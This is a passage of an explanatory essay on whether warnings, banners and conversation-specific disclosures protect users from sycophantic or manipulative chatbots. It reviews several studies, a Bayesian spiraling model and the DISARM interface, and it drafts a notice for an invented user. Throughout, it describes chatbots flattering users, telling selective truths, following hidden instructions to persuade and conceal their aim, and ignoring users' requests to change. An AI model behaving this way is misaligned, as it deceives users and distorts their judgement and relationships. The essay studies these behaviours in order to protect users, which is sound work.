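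A small benefit could still be worth having. The data for the sycophancy banner are compatible with an improvement of at most 0.17 standard deviations. If we assume that scores for intent to repair have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about a quarter of a point. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot lowered intent to repair by half a point compared with a disapproving one, so the banner might undo as much as half of that drop, or none of it.

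The paper's title contrasts shifting perceptions with leaving influence unchanged, but this contrast also depends partly on the significance threshold. The impact banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's sense of being right by nearly as much, 0.09, which was not. The contrast is clearer for intent to repair, on which the same banner had almost no effect.

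A larger trial could settle much of this. With about 650 people per group, each interval extends roughly 0.11 either side of the estimate, so a banner with no effect would fail to meet the rule for a negligible effect about a quarter of the time. With 3,000 people per group, the intervals would extend only about 0.05 either side. If the estimate for the sycophancy banner's effect on feeling right stayed at 0.08, the larger trial would show that the banner helps, but too little to matter by the researchers' standard.

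The trial also covers only one conversation and what people said straight after it. Ruth would see the same banner every evening for months, and might gradually take it in or stop noticing it by the second week.

#### Why a warning might not help

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why a label could change people's opinion of a chatbot without protecting them from it. Their trial does not test the reasons against one another, but a designer would need to respond differently to each.

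One possible explanation is that a label affects people's deliberate assessment of the chatbot, whereas flattery may influence them by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits the finding that the banners left that feeling unchanged. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, neutral-sounding agreement had about as much influence as warm agreement, so a friendly tone can't be the whole explanation. If this account is right, changing the chatbot's behaviour would help Ruth more than improving the notice.

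People may also fail to apply a general warning to themselves. They tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Ruth can read the banner's warning that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong and still see no reason to think that she was wrong about the car. If this is why the banner failed, a notice about her own conversations could work.

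The third possibility is that a label makes people feel they understand how the system works and so rely on it more, in which case warnings could do harm. The trial showed little sign of this, since people who saw the two stronger banners trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again. But someone could trust a chatbot less in general and still feel, wrongly, that she had allowed enough for its flattery this time.

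Susser and Klenk disagree about whether knowing of an influence restores a person's control over it. The results don't clearly support Susser's side, but they don't refute it either, because a user who knows from the banner that the chatbot sometimes flatters people may still not know that it is flattering her.

### A perfect reasoner who knows about the flattery

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that warnings can fail even when people heed them and reason well. The model's user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She has a question with two possible answers, one true and one false, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps.

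1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of an answer, she has a 70% chance of stating that one.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
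4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

#### A user who suspects nothing

In the first version, the user assumes that the chatbot always picks its facts at random. Each message therefore changes her odds, the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, by the same factor:

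new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false answer after only twelve more messages for it than against it. Each message shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a margin of twelve brings them to about 130 to 1, above the 99 to 1 that 99% confidence requires.

In the model, the user almost never spirals if the chatbot is never sycophantic. If it always is, she spirals in half of all conversations, because it echoes whichever answer she happens to favour early on. Spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic. The chatbot supports whatever she said last, which makes her more likely to say it again, even though it isn't trying to convince her of anything.

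Forbidding a chatbot to make things up reduces flattery but doesn't end it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to tell. Suppose Ruth's partner forgot to book the car because he was tired, but she wonders whether it was because he doesn't respect her. The chatbot can truthfully tell her that some people show disrespect through small acts of neglect, and leave out that tired people forget things.

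The model's own numbers show how much this matters. When the user states the false answer, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%, whereas a fact picked at random would support it only 40% of the time. When she states the true answer, a sycophantic chatbot gives her a fact against it only if both facts point that way, which has a chance of (2/5)² = 16%. So if b is her belief in the false answer and every reply is sycophantic,

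chance that the next message supports the false answer = 0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b)

This exceeds one half when b is above about 0.71, and she will then tend to grow more confident in something false, even though the chatbot tells her only true things.

#### A user who has had the warning

In the second version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and knows exactly how it chooses its replies. She doesn't know how often it flatters, so she estimates this rate, π, while she thinks about her question. If the replies keep matching what she has just said, she raises her estimate and gives them less weight.

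This made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy, and on average she estimated the chatbot's habits fairly well. But when the chatbot could make things up, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial one at values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. She can learn how often it flatters her without being able to tell which messages are flattery, and an unlucky run of messages can look like good evidence. From 0.6 upwards, the rate of spirals fell, because such frequent flattery is easy to spot.

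The informed user did worse with a chatbot that could use only true facts than with one that made things up. With the truthful chatbot, she spiralled more often as π rose, and significantly more often than the baseline once π reached 0.2. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions. A company may therefore make its warning to users less useful if it stops its chatbot from inventing evidence but not from agreeing too readily.

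These results are more encouraging about warnings than the paper's title suggests. Probability theory implies that a perfect reasoner with a correct model of her source will become 99% sure of a false answer in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. For the unsuspecting user, the rate can reach 1 in 2. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate harms many people when a product has a billion users.

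The informed user also has advantages that a banner could not give her. She knows every rule the chatbot follows, applies that knowledge to each message and never gets angry with her partner. Real people may suspect flattery and do little about it. The researchers mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

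The user in the model hears about her question only from the chatbot, but Ruth can also ask her sister or her partner. A warning that prompted her to ask them could help her more than one that made her trust the chatbot slightly less. The model also concerns a question with a true answer, so it can't show what happens when Ruth asks whether her partner should have known she was upset.

### Lessons about AI

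The evidence on teaching people more than fits in a banner is thin so far and mostly discouraging. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. People can sometimes check such recommendations, but flattery about their own conduct is harder to check.

Inoculation, a related idea from persuasion research, means warning people about a technique before they meet it, in the hope that they will recognise and resist it. Marvel and Ju (2026) applied the idea to sycophancy in political discussions, where agreement from a chatbot can make people overconfident in what they know. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce this overconfidence.

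Both results agree with the label trial and make it less likely that its weak effects came from its particular banners or its focus on personal conflicts. Neither shows what a long course would do, or one in which people practised on their own conversations. Ruth might learn more from describing a quarrel to the chatbot twice, once as herself and once as her partner, than from reading that chatbots tend to agree. It would take her ten minutes, and she would see the chatbot side with whichever person she wrote as.

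### Whether reminders can do harm

The concern so far has been that general warnings achieve too little. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, and Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, argue in a journal commentary that reminding people that a chatbot is artificial might also hurt them. Campos-Castillo set out the argument in her interview with Higley. The evidence for its several parts varies a good deal.

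She says that attached users usually already know a chatbot isn't human, as Namvarpour and colleagues also found, and argues that reminders could strengthen the attachment. Many people confide in chatbots because they believe that a program, unlike a person, won't judge them or gossip. Decades of research show that sharing intimate details deepens attachment. A reminder that the listener is a program might therefore encourage someone to share more. Each step in this argument is plausible, but the interview cites no study in which reminders led anyone to confide more.

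Reminders might also cause distress. Campos-Castillo refers to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get real support from a companion but are sad that it is artificial. The widower who talks to his companion each evening could well find it painful to read, every time he stays up late, that it can't feel human emotion. The research describes the sadness but doesn't show that reminders increase it.

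Her gravest concern is for people who have nobody else to rely on. She fears that reminding them that their companion does not exist in this world might increase the risk of suicide in those who want to join it. She cites press coverage of two teenagers who died after talking regularly with chatbots. Both had written a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether that interest led to the chatbot use or whether other troubles explain both. Nothing in these cases shows that a reminder played any part.

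The label trial can't settle the matter. Its basic banner, which told people that the chatbot was not human, made no detectable difference to how understood or cared for they felt. But these people were discussing one conflict with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the argument concerns people who are deeply attached to a chatbot. The trial was also too small to rule out a rare harm. If none of 650 people had a severe reaction to a banner, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 220.

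The case against reminders is therefore more a reason to test them on attached users, with support available to anyone who becomes distressed, than a reason to abolish them. Meanwhile, designers have some choice over wording and timing. A law may require a company to state that its companion is artificial, but it doesn't require the company to do so in the middle of a message about a bereavement. The company could also use the notice to tell users how to reach a person.

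### What a general warning can still do

The basic banner is useful to people who don't know they are talking to a program. SB 243's rule about chatbots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human serves that purpose, and SB 1119 leaves it in place. The label trial is not evidence against such a rule, because its participants had signed up to talk to a chatbot or could easily tell they were talking to one.

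Warnings about sycophancy may also affect how much people use a product. The sycophancy banner lowered people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. If they did return less often, they would have fewer flattering conversations, so the warning could protect them a little even if it didn't weaken the effect of each conversation. This is a guess, because nobody in the trial had the chance to return.

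A general warning can also give users some of the accurate information they need to judge whether they would endorse a dynamic on reflection. It could tell Ruth that her chatbot tends to take the user's side, that it gets only one version of a quarrel, and that she can change the setting or look at a summary of her past conversations. She can act on this without anyone reading her chats. A general warning may be the only help available to users who refuse to let a company analyse their conversations.

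To find out whether such a notice works, designers should measure what people do after a conversation as well as what they think of the chatbot. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that its label made users more sceptical, even if those users still apologised as little as before. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection". Companies have an obvious reason to prefer labels to retraining a chatbot that people enjoy. Klenk's complaint about educating the public instead of regulating those who influence it also applies here.

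A company should also not treat continued use after a general warning as consent. Ruth may have seen the banner a hundred times and still not know that the chatbot took her side in all fifteen quarrels.

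## Disclosures about the user's own conversation

A specific disclosure would give Ruth the fact that the banner leaves out. In 2015, researchers gave Facebook users a similar disclosure by showing them what the site had been hiding from them. The results are still a useful guide to how people react.

### What Facebook's feed left out

An algorithm chooses which of a user's friends' posts appear in Facebook's News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them didn't know this. They thought the feed contained everything their friends posted, and that they must have scrolled past anything they missed.

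The researchers built a tool called FeedVis, which showed everything a participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week beside only the posts that had reached the participant's feed. Many participants were surprised, and some were angry. Several had believed that certain friends never posted, when Facebook had been leaving those friends' posts out. One had concluded from a friend's silence that they weren't close, and that remark gave the paper its title. The hidden filter had influenced what people believed about their friendships, much as Ruth's chatbot may be influencing what she believes about her partner.

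Participants could then rearrange the results. On average they moved only 17% of the posts between "shown" and "hidden", but 43% of their friends to a different category. By the end, more than half had come to appreciate the filter. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, while one had left Facebook because she felt lied to. Twenty-one had started to influence what the feed showed them, for example by changing the settings or being choosier about what they "liked".

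If the researchers had asked for a verdict in the first five minutes, they would have recorded many rejections that didn't last. Participants' later calm doesn't prove they endorsed the filter, since ten people never replied and some seemed resigned to it as a condition of using a free service. But FeedVis let people see the alternative and try changing things before they decided. A notice that gave Ruth only a count of quarrels would give her less information to judge by.

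### How DISARM works

Motahhare Eslami, who led the Facebook study, later worked on a similar tool for chatbots. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues describe DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation during a conversation. It covers 17 tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and sorts them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. It also flags hidden incentives, which are aims the chatbot pursues without telling the user, such as making her depend on it. The lists of tactics and incentives both come from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026).

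1. The user chats normally until the chatbot has replied three times. After a pause for reading, a compulsory notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. Tags also appear on any earlier replies that used a tactic, and a short tutorial explains the interface.
2. From then on, each reply that uses a tactic carries a small tag naming the kind of pressure. The user doesn't have to do anything about it.
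3. If she clicks on a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase and names the tactic. One sentence explains how the tactic may be affecting her, and another describes the incentive it may serve. Other replies that use the same kind of pressure light up too.
4. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and incentives, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. It shrinks to a button in the corner during the chat and opens in full at the end.

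The design draws heavily on interviews with 12 people who tried an early version and then reviewed their chats with a researcher. That version had a permanent side panel listing every tactic and incentive so far, with excerpts. People rarely used the panel, which they found overwhelming, and preferred to get on with the conversation. The tags, which needed no clicking, were more popular. One participant said they gave a name to a feeling of being pushed.

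Smith and colleagues dropped the panel, kept a shorter summary and put the details behind a click. They also delayed the first notice, which had sometimes appeared before people finished reading the reply it was about. They made the chatbot's manipulation subtler, because people who had already spotted it saw little reason to open an explanation. All 12 participants were under 36, had a degree or were studying for one, and came from the researchers' own networks. Less experienced users might find even the shortened version difficult.

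### The trial

Smith and colleagues tested DISARM with 488 American adults. Each person rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then picked a topic from the statements they believed least and were least sure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot had secret instructions to make them believe the statement. After seven to ten messages, they rated the statement again. Everyone talked to the same manipulative chatbot, but 238 people, chosen at random, had DISARM and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

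On average, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7.9 to 16.3 points, so DISARM may have prevented between about half and all of the usual shift.

DISARM also made people think worse of the chatbot.

| Rating out of 7 | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
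|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The chatbot was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Trust in the chatbot's character fell further than trust in its ability. Some of the distrust also spread to other systems. In the DISARM group, agreement that AI assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 before the study to 4.18 after it, while in the other group it hardly changed. Becoming more wary of AI assistants may be reasonable after meeting a manipulative chatbot, but it would be harmful if the interface had been wrong about the chatbot.

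People with DISARM mostly resisted the chatbot without confronting it. They carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages, disputed the substance of what the chatbot said in 28%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. The researchers didn't analyse the other group's messages this way, so it is unknown whether DISARM made people argue more.

### What the trial leaves open

#### DISARM could read the chatbot's plan

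DISARM took its labels from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, so the interface didn't have to detect anything. In each plan, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one incentive. A designer studying another company's product won't have access to such plans. In Ruth's case there may be no plan to read, because nobody instructed her chatbot to flatter her.

Smith and colleagues did try to work from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies separately, and then a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

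kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers' agreement with each other was moderate at best, with a kappa of between 0.35 and 0.49. The model's kappa with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the replies, a kappa of 0.4 means agreeing on 70% of them, and a kappa of 0.05 means agreeing on 52.5%.

A better model might improve the second figure, but the first is harder to fix. If two people who worked on the study often disagree about what counts as manipulation, a classifier has no settled answer to learn. Ruth's designer can avoid some of this trouble by asking a narrower question, such as whether a reply told Ruth she was right. Two readers should agree more easily on that than on whether the reply manipulated her.

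Even a correct label doesn't show that a tactic worked. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with a chatbot, which in most cases had a hidden aim, and measured how far their beliefs moved. They then tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Almost none of the scores correlated with the size of the shift. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. Models asked to predict the shift directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, although part of that task is easy because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can hardly move up. A designer who finds flattery in Ruth's chats can therefore tell her it is there, but not that it changed her mind.

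#### Nobody tested false alarms

Both groups in the DISARM trial used a manipulative chatbot, so a warning about manipulation was always justified. The trial therefore can't show how people would respond if the interface flagged honest advice. They might dismiss it just as readily, and the base-rate example showed how often a detector of rare patterns will flag harmless conversations.

To find out, researchers could add an honest chatbot and mistakenly tag some of its replies on purpose. A good interface would protect people from the manipulative chatbot without making them reject everything the honest one told them. If both chatbots lost equal influence, DISARM would be making people more suspicious in general.

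#### People may have deferred to the interface

DISARM told people that the chatbot was trying to influence them and which belief it was promoting, and shortly afterwards the researchers asked how strongly they held that belief. Some may have thought it over, but others may have lowered their rating simply because an official-looking interface had called the advice tainted. They would then have been deferring to the interface instead of the chatbot, which isn't reflection, even if it kept them from a bad belief.

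The choice of statements is another difficulty. Three of the eight were about the usefulness of AI, such as for emotional support, and a fourth was that companies generally act in users' best interests. Discovering that an AI system is manipulating you is a good reason to believe these less, however well you resist its arguments. Of the 238 people with DISARM, 100 discussed one of these four statements. The effect did not differ significantly between topics, which is somewhat reassuring, but one topic had only 14 people.

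Researchers could test for deference by placing some tags at random instead of following the chatbot's plan, and telling participants afterwards. If random tags protected people just as well, the protection would come from the warning itself, not from anything the tags helped them see. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together in a single session, so it is unclear which parts helped or how long the benefit lasts.

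Nobody asked the participants whether they would endorse being influenced in this way, which is the main question for Ruth. A tool that stopped the chatbot from influencing her at all might still not help her decide whether she wants it to agree with her.

### Why banners can fail where DISARM worked

In the label trial, banners about sycophancy had little or no effect on how people judged their own conflicts. DISARM's much larger effect doesn't contradict this, because the two trials differed in several ways. A third trial helps to separate the effects of those differences.

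Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, modelled on the kind of disclosure EU law has required since August 2026. The last group saw the same label plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including an instruction to hide that aim.

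Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The label did not reduce this shift, although nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. This is probably because people already knew that they were talking to an AI, as at least 98% did in every group. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% thought they remembered one.

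| | Label trial | Disclosure of intent | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Agreement with what the user had done | Arguments for a policy | Steering towards a belief the user doubted |
| Fullest notice | The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong, and this can do harm | The chatbot's aim and instructions | The tactics and aims in this conversation |
| Timing | Throughout the chat | Before the chat, with a banner during it | From the third reply onwards |
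| Outcome | How right people felt, and their intent to repair | Support for the policy | Belief in a general statement |
| Reduction in influence, in standard deviations | 0.09 at most, not significant | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The kind of influence probably matters most for Ruth. People using DISARM could resist influence by keeping their existing beliefs. Sycophancy starts from what a person already thinks, so to resist it she has to consider that she may have been wrong, which is much less pleasant. The 78% figure therefore doesn't predict how much a similar tool would help her.

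The notices also differed in how specific they were. Readers can easily assume that a general banner doesn't apply to them. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this to preventive medicine, where people act on a risk once they feel personally susceptible to it. A figure like "fifteen out of fifteen" is harder to dismiss. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice still halved the effect, even though everyone who discussed the same policy saw the same notice before the chatbot wrote anything. A designer who can tell users something important that they don't know about the system may not need to analyse their conversations.

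Timing may have helped DISARM, because its notice came when the conversation already contained something to point to. But that timing can't be essential, since the disclosure of intent worked from the beginning. The outcomes also differ. Ruth might accept that the chatbot flatters her, and even that she was wrong about the car, but still not want to apologise.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give people with real conflicts the same sycophantic chatbot and randomly assign them no notice, a banner or a specific disclosure. They would need about 700 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, and they should check a few weeks later whether anyone had apologised. Without such a trial, the idea that a specific notice would help Ruth more than a banner is only a reasonable guess.

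### Other ways to show someone the pattern

#### A summary of months

DISARM covers one conversation, whereas Ruth's pattern built up over many. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested a report on people's whole chat histories. Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude uploaded about 140,000 messages, some more than three years old. A model sorted the personal questions into two kinds, which the report called "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Five screens of charts showed each person how their mix of the two had changed over time and in different areas of life, with examples from their own messages.

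Only 12 of the 52 participants had correctly named their most frequent way of using AI, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked it to decide for them. After seeing the report, 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Asked what they would change, 19 intended to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions, seven wanted to use AI more, and six planned no change. The researchers didn't check whether anyone followed through.

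This study is the closest existing test of what Ruth needs, and it suggests that a long summary can tell people something new that they find useful. However, participants may have deferred to the report. Many were surprised by it, yet 92% agreed that it was accurate, and they can't have checked thousands of messages. The two labels were meant to be neutral, but few people would be proud to learn that they mostly say "tell me what to think". The participants were also unusually willing to share their chats, and only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study.

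The report covered what people asked for, so a version for Ruth would also have to cover the chatbot's replies. Its designers should be careful about what else they chart. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own support chatbots, one participant wanted graphs of topics, time spent and changes in mood after each chat. Ruth's mood probably does improve every time the chatbot tells her that she was right, so a mood graph would make those chats look good for her.

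#### The reply she could have had

A designer can also show Ruth another answer to the same message. Some users already do this themselves. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who gave the same prompt to different chatbots, or to older versions of ChatGPT, and noticed that one praised what another criticised.

Choosing a reply for comparison is difficult. It could be neutral or challenging, like the chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues compared in their study of satisfaction with other people. If the designer shows Ruth a challenging reply, she may conclude that her only choice is between comfort and criticism. A neutral reply is the fairer comparison, and the designer could show both kinds.

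Another method keeps the chatbot the same and changes the question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea. A neutral version says only that people were quiet and asks what this might mean, and a third version adds that the writer may be reading too much into it. If a model agrees with all three, it is probably following the user's lead. The paper cautions that such variants don't prove sycophancy by themselves, which makes sense because a person who reports open dislike has given the model different evidence from a person who reports silence. For Ruth, the designer could change "he forgot the car because he doesn't care" to "he forgot the car" and put the two answers side by side.

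*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) proposes but doesn't test an interface that shows which remembered details went into each reply. With it, Ruth might see that the chatbot's view of this week's quarrel relied on a note from March that her partner "never listens", which she wrote when she was furious. A count of quarrels wouldn't show her this part of the explanation.

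#### Questions in place of verdicts

A notice could ask Ruth, "What do you think the chatbot would have told your partner?" rather than tell her what to make of the pattern. An experiment cited in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) gives this approach some indirect support. Participants became better at spotting flawed reasoning when a model phrased its explanations as questions.

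People don't always enjoy being made to think, though. Cheng and colleagues, who built the chat-history report, also trained models to give fewer verdicts and asked 198 people to compare the new replies with the originals. People preferred the new reply 46% of the time. They chose it 53% of the time as the one that would help them develop their own interpretation, which is not significantly better than chance. A question can also be as loaded as a statement, as in "Why do you think you need it to agree with you?" Ruth can't learn by introspection that the count is fifteen out of fifteen, so any question should come after the facts.

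#### The system's own incentives

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure is the best evidence that it helps to tell people what a system is for. The disclosure also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for the campaign, so organisations have a reason to keep such notices vague. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the organisation chooses to report, and they want it to be binding and open to audit.

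However, less persuasion doesn't always mean better judgment. Their chatbot was instructed to argue with facts and evidence, so some of the people it failed to persuade may have ignored a good argument. Disclosing a bias can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

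Ruth's chatbot has no secret instructions, so its company could truthfully tell her that nobody ordered it to take her side. But that would make the pattern sound more innocent than it is. A useful disclosure would explain how training rewards agreement and how the company makes money. This is less dramatic than revealing secret instructions and may well have less effect.

#### Another person

Ruth could go through the summary with her sister or a counsellor. A person outside the dynamic might notice that she quotes the chatbot when she talks about her partner, and could ask follow-up questions that a fixed notice can't.

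There is very little evidence for this kind of coaching. In *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026), a set of interviews with experts on using AI thoughtfully, one expert stressed the value of being able to "discuss and reflect in a team". The expert was giving an opinion about using AI well, and the interviews did not test whether a coach helps anyone judge an AI companion. A coach also has their own opinions about marriage, costs money and can read Ruth's chats. It seems sensible to offer a coach to people who want company while they think, and to let Ruth choose the coach.

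### A notice for Ruth

Suppose that Ruth has allowed the company to look back through her chats. A designer who disapproved of what she found there might write this:

> **Warning: your chatbot is manipulating you**
>
> For months it has flattered you by taking your side in every quarrel. Because of this, you have stopped apologising and your relationship is suffering. It does this to keep you hooked. Most people would want an honest chatbot.
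>
> **Switch to honest mode** or **Ignore this warning**

A descriptive version might read as follows. The figures are invented, like the rest of Ruth's story.

> **Your chats about quarrels, March to June**
>
> You described 15 quarrels with your partner. In all 15, the chatbot told you that you were right, and in 4 it also suggested something you could have done differently. It had only your account. We rewrote each quarrel as your partner might have described it and gave that version to the same model, which told him he was right in 12 of the 15. Our versions may not be fair to either of you. Nobody instructed the chatbot to take your side, but we trained it partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. We also earn more when users keep their subscriptions. The chatbot can respond in other ways, for example by asking what your partner said. You can read a sample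 reply here, along with all 15 originals. Do you want it to go on responding to your quarrels as it does now? You can choose **Yes**, **No**, **I'm not sure** or **Ask me later**, and change your answer at any time.

Each difference between them has a reason.

| Judgmental version | Descriptive version | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Manipulating" and "flattered" | "Told you that you were right" | Ruth can check the plain statement against her chats. The other words imply an intention or an insincerity that the chats can't establish. |
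| "In every quarrel" | 15 out of 15, with dates and the 4 suggestions | Exact figures are easier to dispute, and the suggestions count in the chatbot's favour. |
| No comparison | The rewritten quarrels | Ruth may have been right 15 times. The comparison shows how little the chatbot's agreement says about that. |
| "You have stopped apologising and your relationship is suffering" | Left out | The company doesn't know this. Experiments show average effects on groups, and Ruth is the one who knows what happens at home. |
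| "To keep you hooked" | Ratings and subscriptions | The company can vouch for how it trained the model and how it makes money. "Hooked" suggests a plan, and an addiction as well. |
| "Most people would want an honest chatbot" | Left out | What other people want is no guide to what Ruth wants, and the phrase invites her to conform. |
| No description of the alternative | A sample reply | Without one, she might assume that every chatbot behaves like this, or that "honest" means harsh. |
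| "Honest mode" or "Ignore this warning" | Four plain answers | The first pair of buttons makes one choice sound virtuous and the other reckless, and leaves no room for doubt. |

The descriptive version is several times as long, and people who ignored DISARM's side panel might well ignore it too. The designer could show the first paragraph and let Ruth open the rest. The buttons should still come at the end, because someone who has read only the count doesn't have an accurate account of the dynamic. Ruth's notice can wait for a quiet morning, whereas DISARM had to interrupt people because its chatbot was steering them at that moment.

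The designer must also decide what counts as telling Ruth that she was right. "You were right to be angry" surely counts, but "It makes sense that you felt hurt" may not, since a friend could say it to both partners. If nine replies were of the first kind and six of the second, "all 15" would be false, and the notice should give the two numbers separately.

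## What to do after the user has seen the dynamic

Ruth's notice ends with four possible answers. If she chooses "Ask me later", the company only has to ask her again later. Each of the other three requires a different response.

### If she wants it to continue

If Ruth has read an accurate account, had time to think and answered "Yes", the chatbot should go on taking her side. The designer can ask her once more after a few weeks, as long as users who answered "No" are asked again too. If she confirms her answer, the company should not raise the subject again.

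Asking repeatedly can lead the company to switch off a dynamic that the user is still happy with. Suppose the company asks every month and acts on the first "No", and a contented user has a 5% chance of answering "No" each time because she is tired or hopes to make the question go away. Her chance of getting through a year without a single "No" is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%, so the company would switch off the dynamic for 46% of contented users within a year.

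Proposed European rules on consent give some idea of how long a company should wait before asking again. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a European Commission proposal under which a company would have to wait at least six months after someone refused consent to the use of their data. Usercentrics' *What to Know About the European Commission's Digital Omnibus Package* reports that in October 2026 the Council, which represents the member governments, backed a wait of at least four months. Neither version is law yet. These proposals protect people who have refused a company's request. Ruth has instead said yes to a chatbot, but repeated questions could wear her down in the same way.

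Some events do justify asking again sooner:

- The dynamic changes. After a model update, for example, the chatbot might start telling Ruth to leave her partner, which she never approved.
- The company finds a mistake in the account it gave her.
- She writes that she regrets relying on the chatbot, or keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it.
- She asks to look at the question again.

More frequent use is not enough, because she may simply be enjoying what she chose.

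### If she wants it to change but wants to stay

Users often try to change a companion by telling it what they dislike, but this can fail. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, includes a post from a Replika user whose companion asked about his ex-wife every day, no matter what he told it.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman liked that her companion took her side when she described problems with a boyfriend, but it also turned every topic towards sex. She told it she disliked this, and they argued, but it continued. She had no effective way to change only the part of the relationship she disliked.

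A setting outside the conversation could be more reliable. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model that enforces the user's rules. It would control which memories the model receives and block replies that break the rules. Many of the components exist, but the researchers have not tested the complete system. They acknowledge that giving users more control might also deepen their attachment.

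With a system like this, Ruth could choose from several changes:

- The chatbot comforts her without saying who was right.
- It asks what her partner said.
- It discusses each quarrel without drawing on notes about earlier ones.
- It declines to discuss quarrels at all.

The user should be able to preview how the chatbot would respond to one of her old quarrels under each setting. After a month, the company should count again how often the chatbot told her she was right, and show her the result. If it still sided with her in seven of eight quarrels, the company has not carried out her decision.

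Ruth should also be able to change her mind, though she may not want to do that at eleven at night in the middle of a quarrel. While calm, she could ask for a one-day delay before the old behaviour returns. The company should offer this delay but not impose it.

### If she wants to leave and can't

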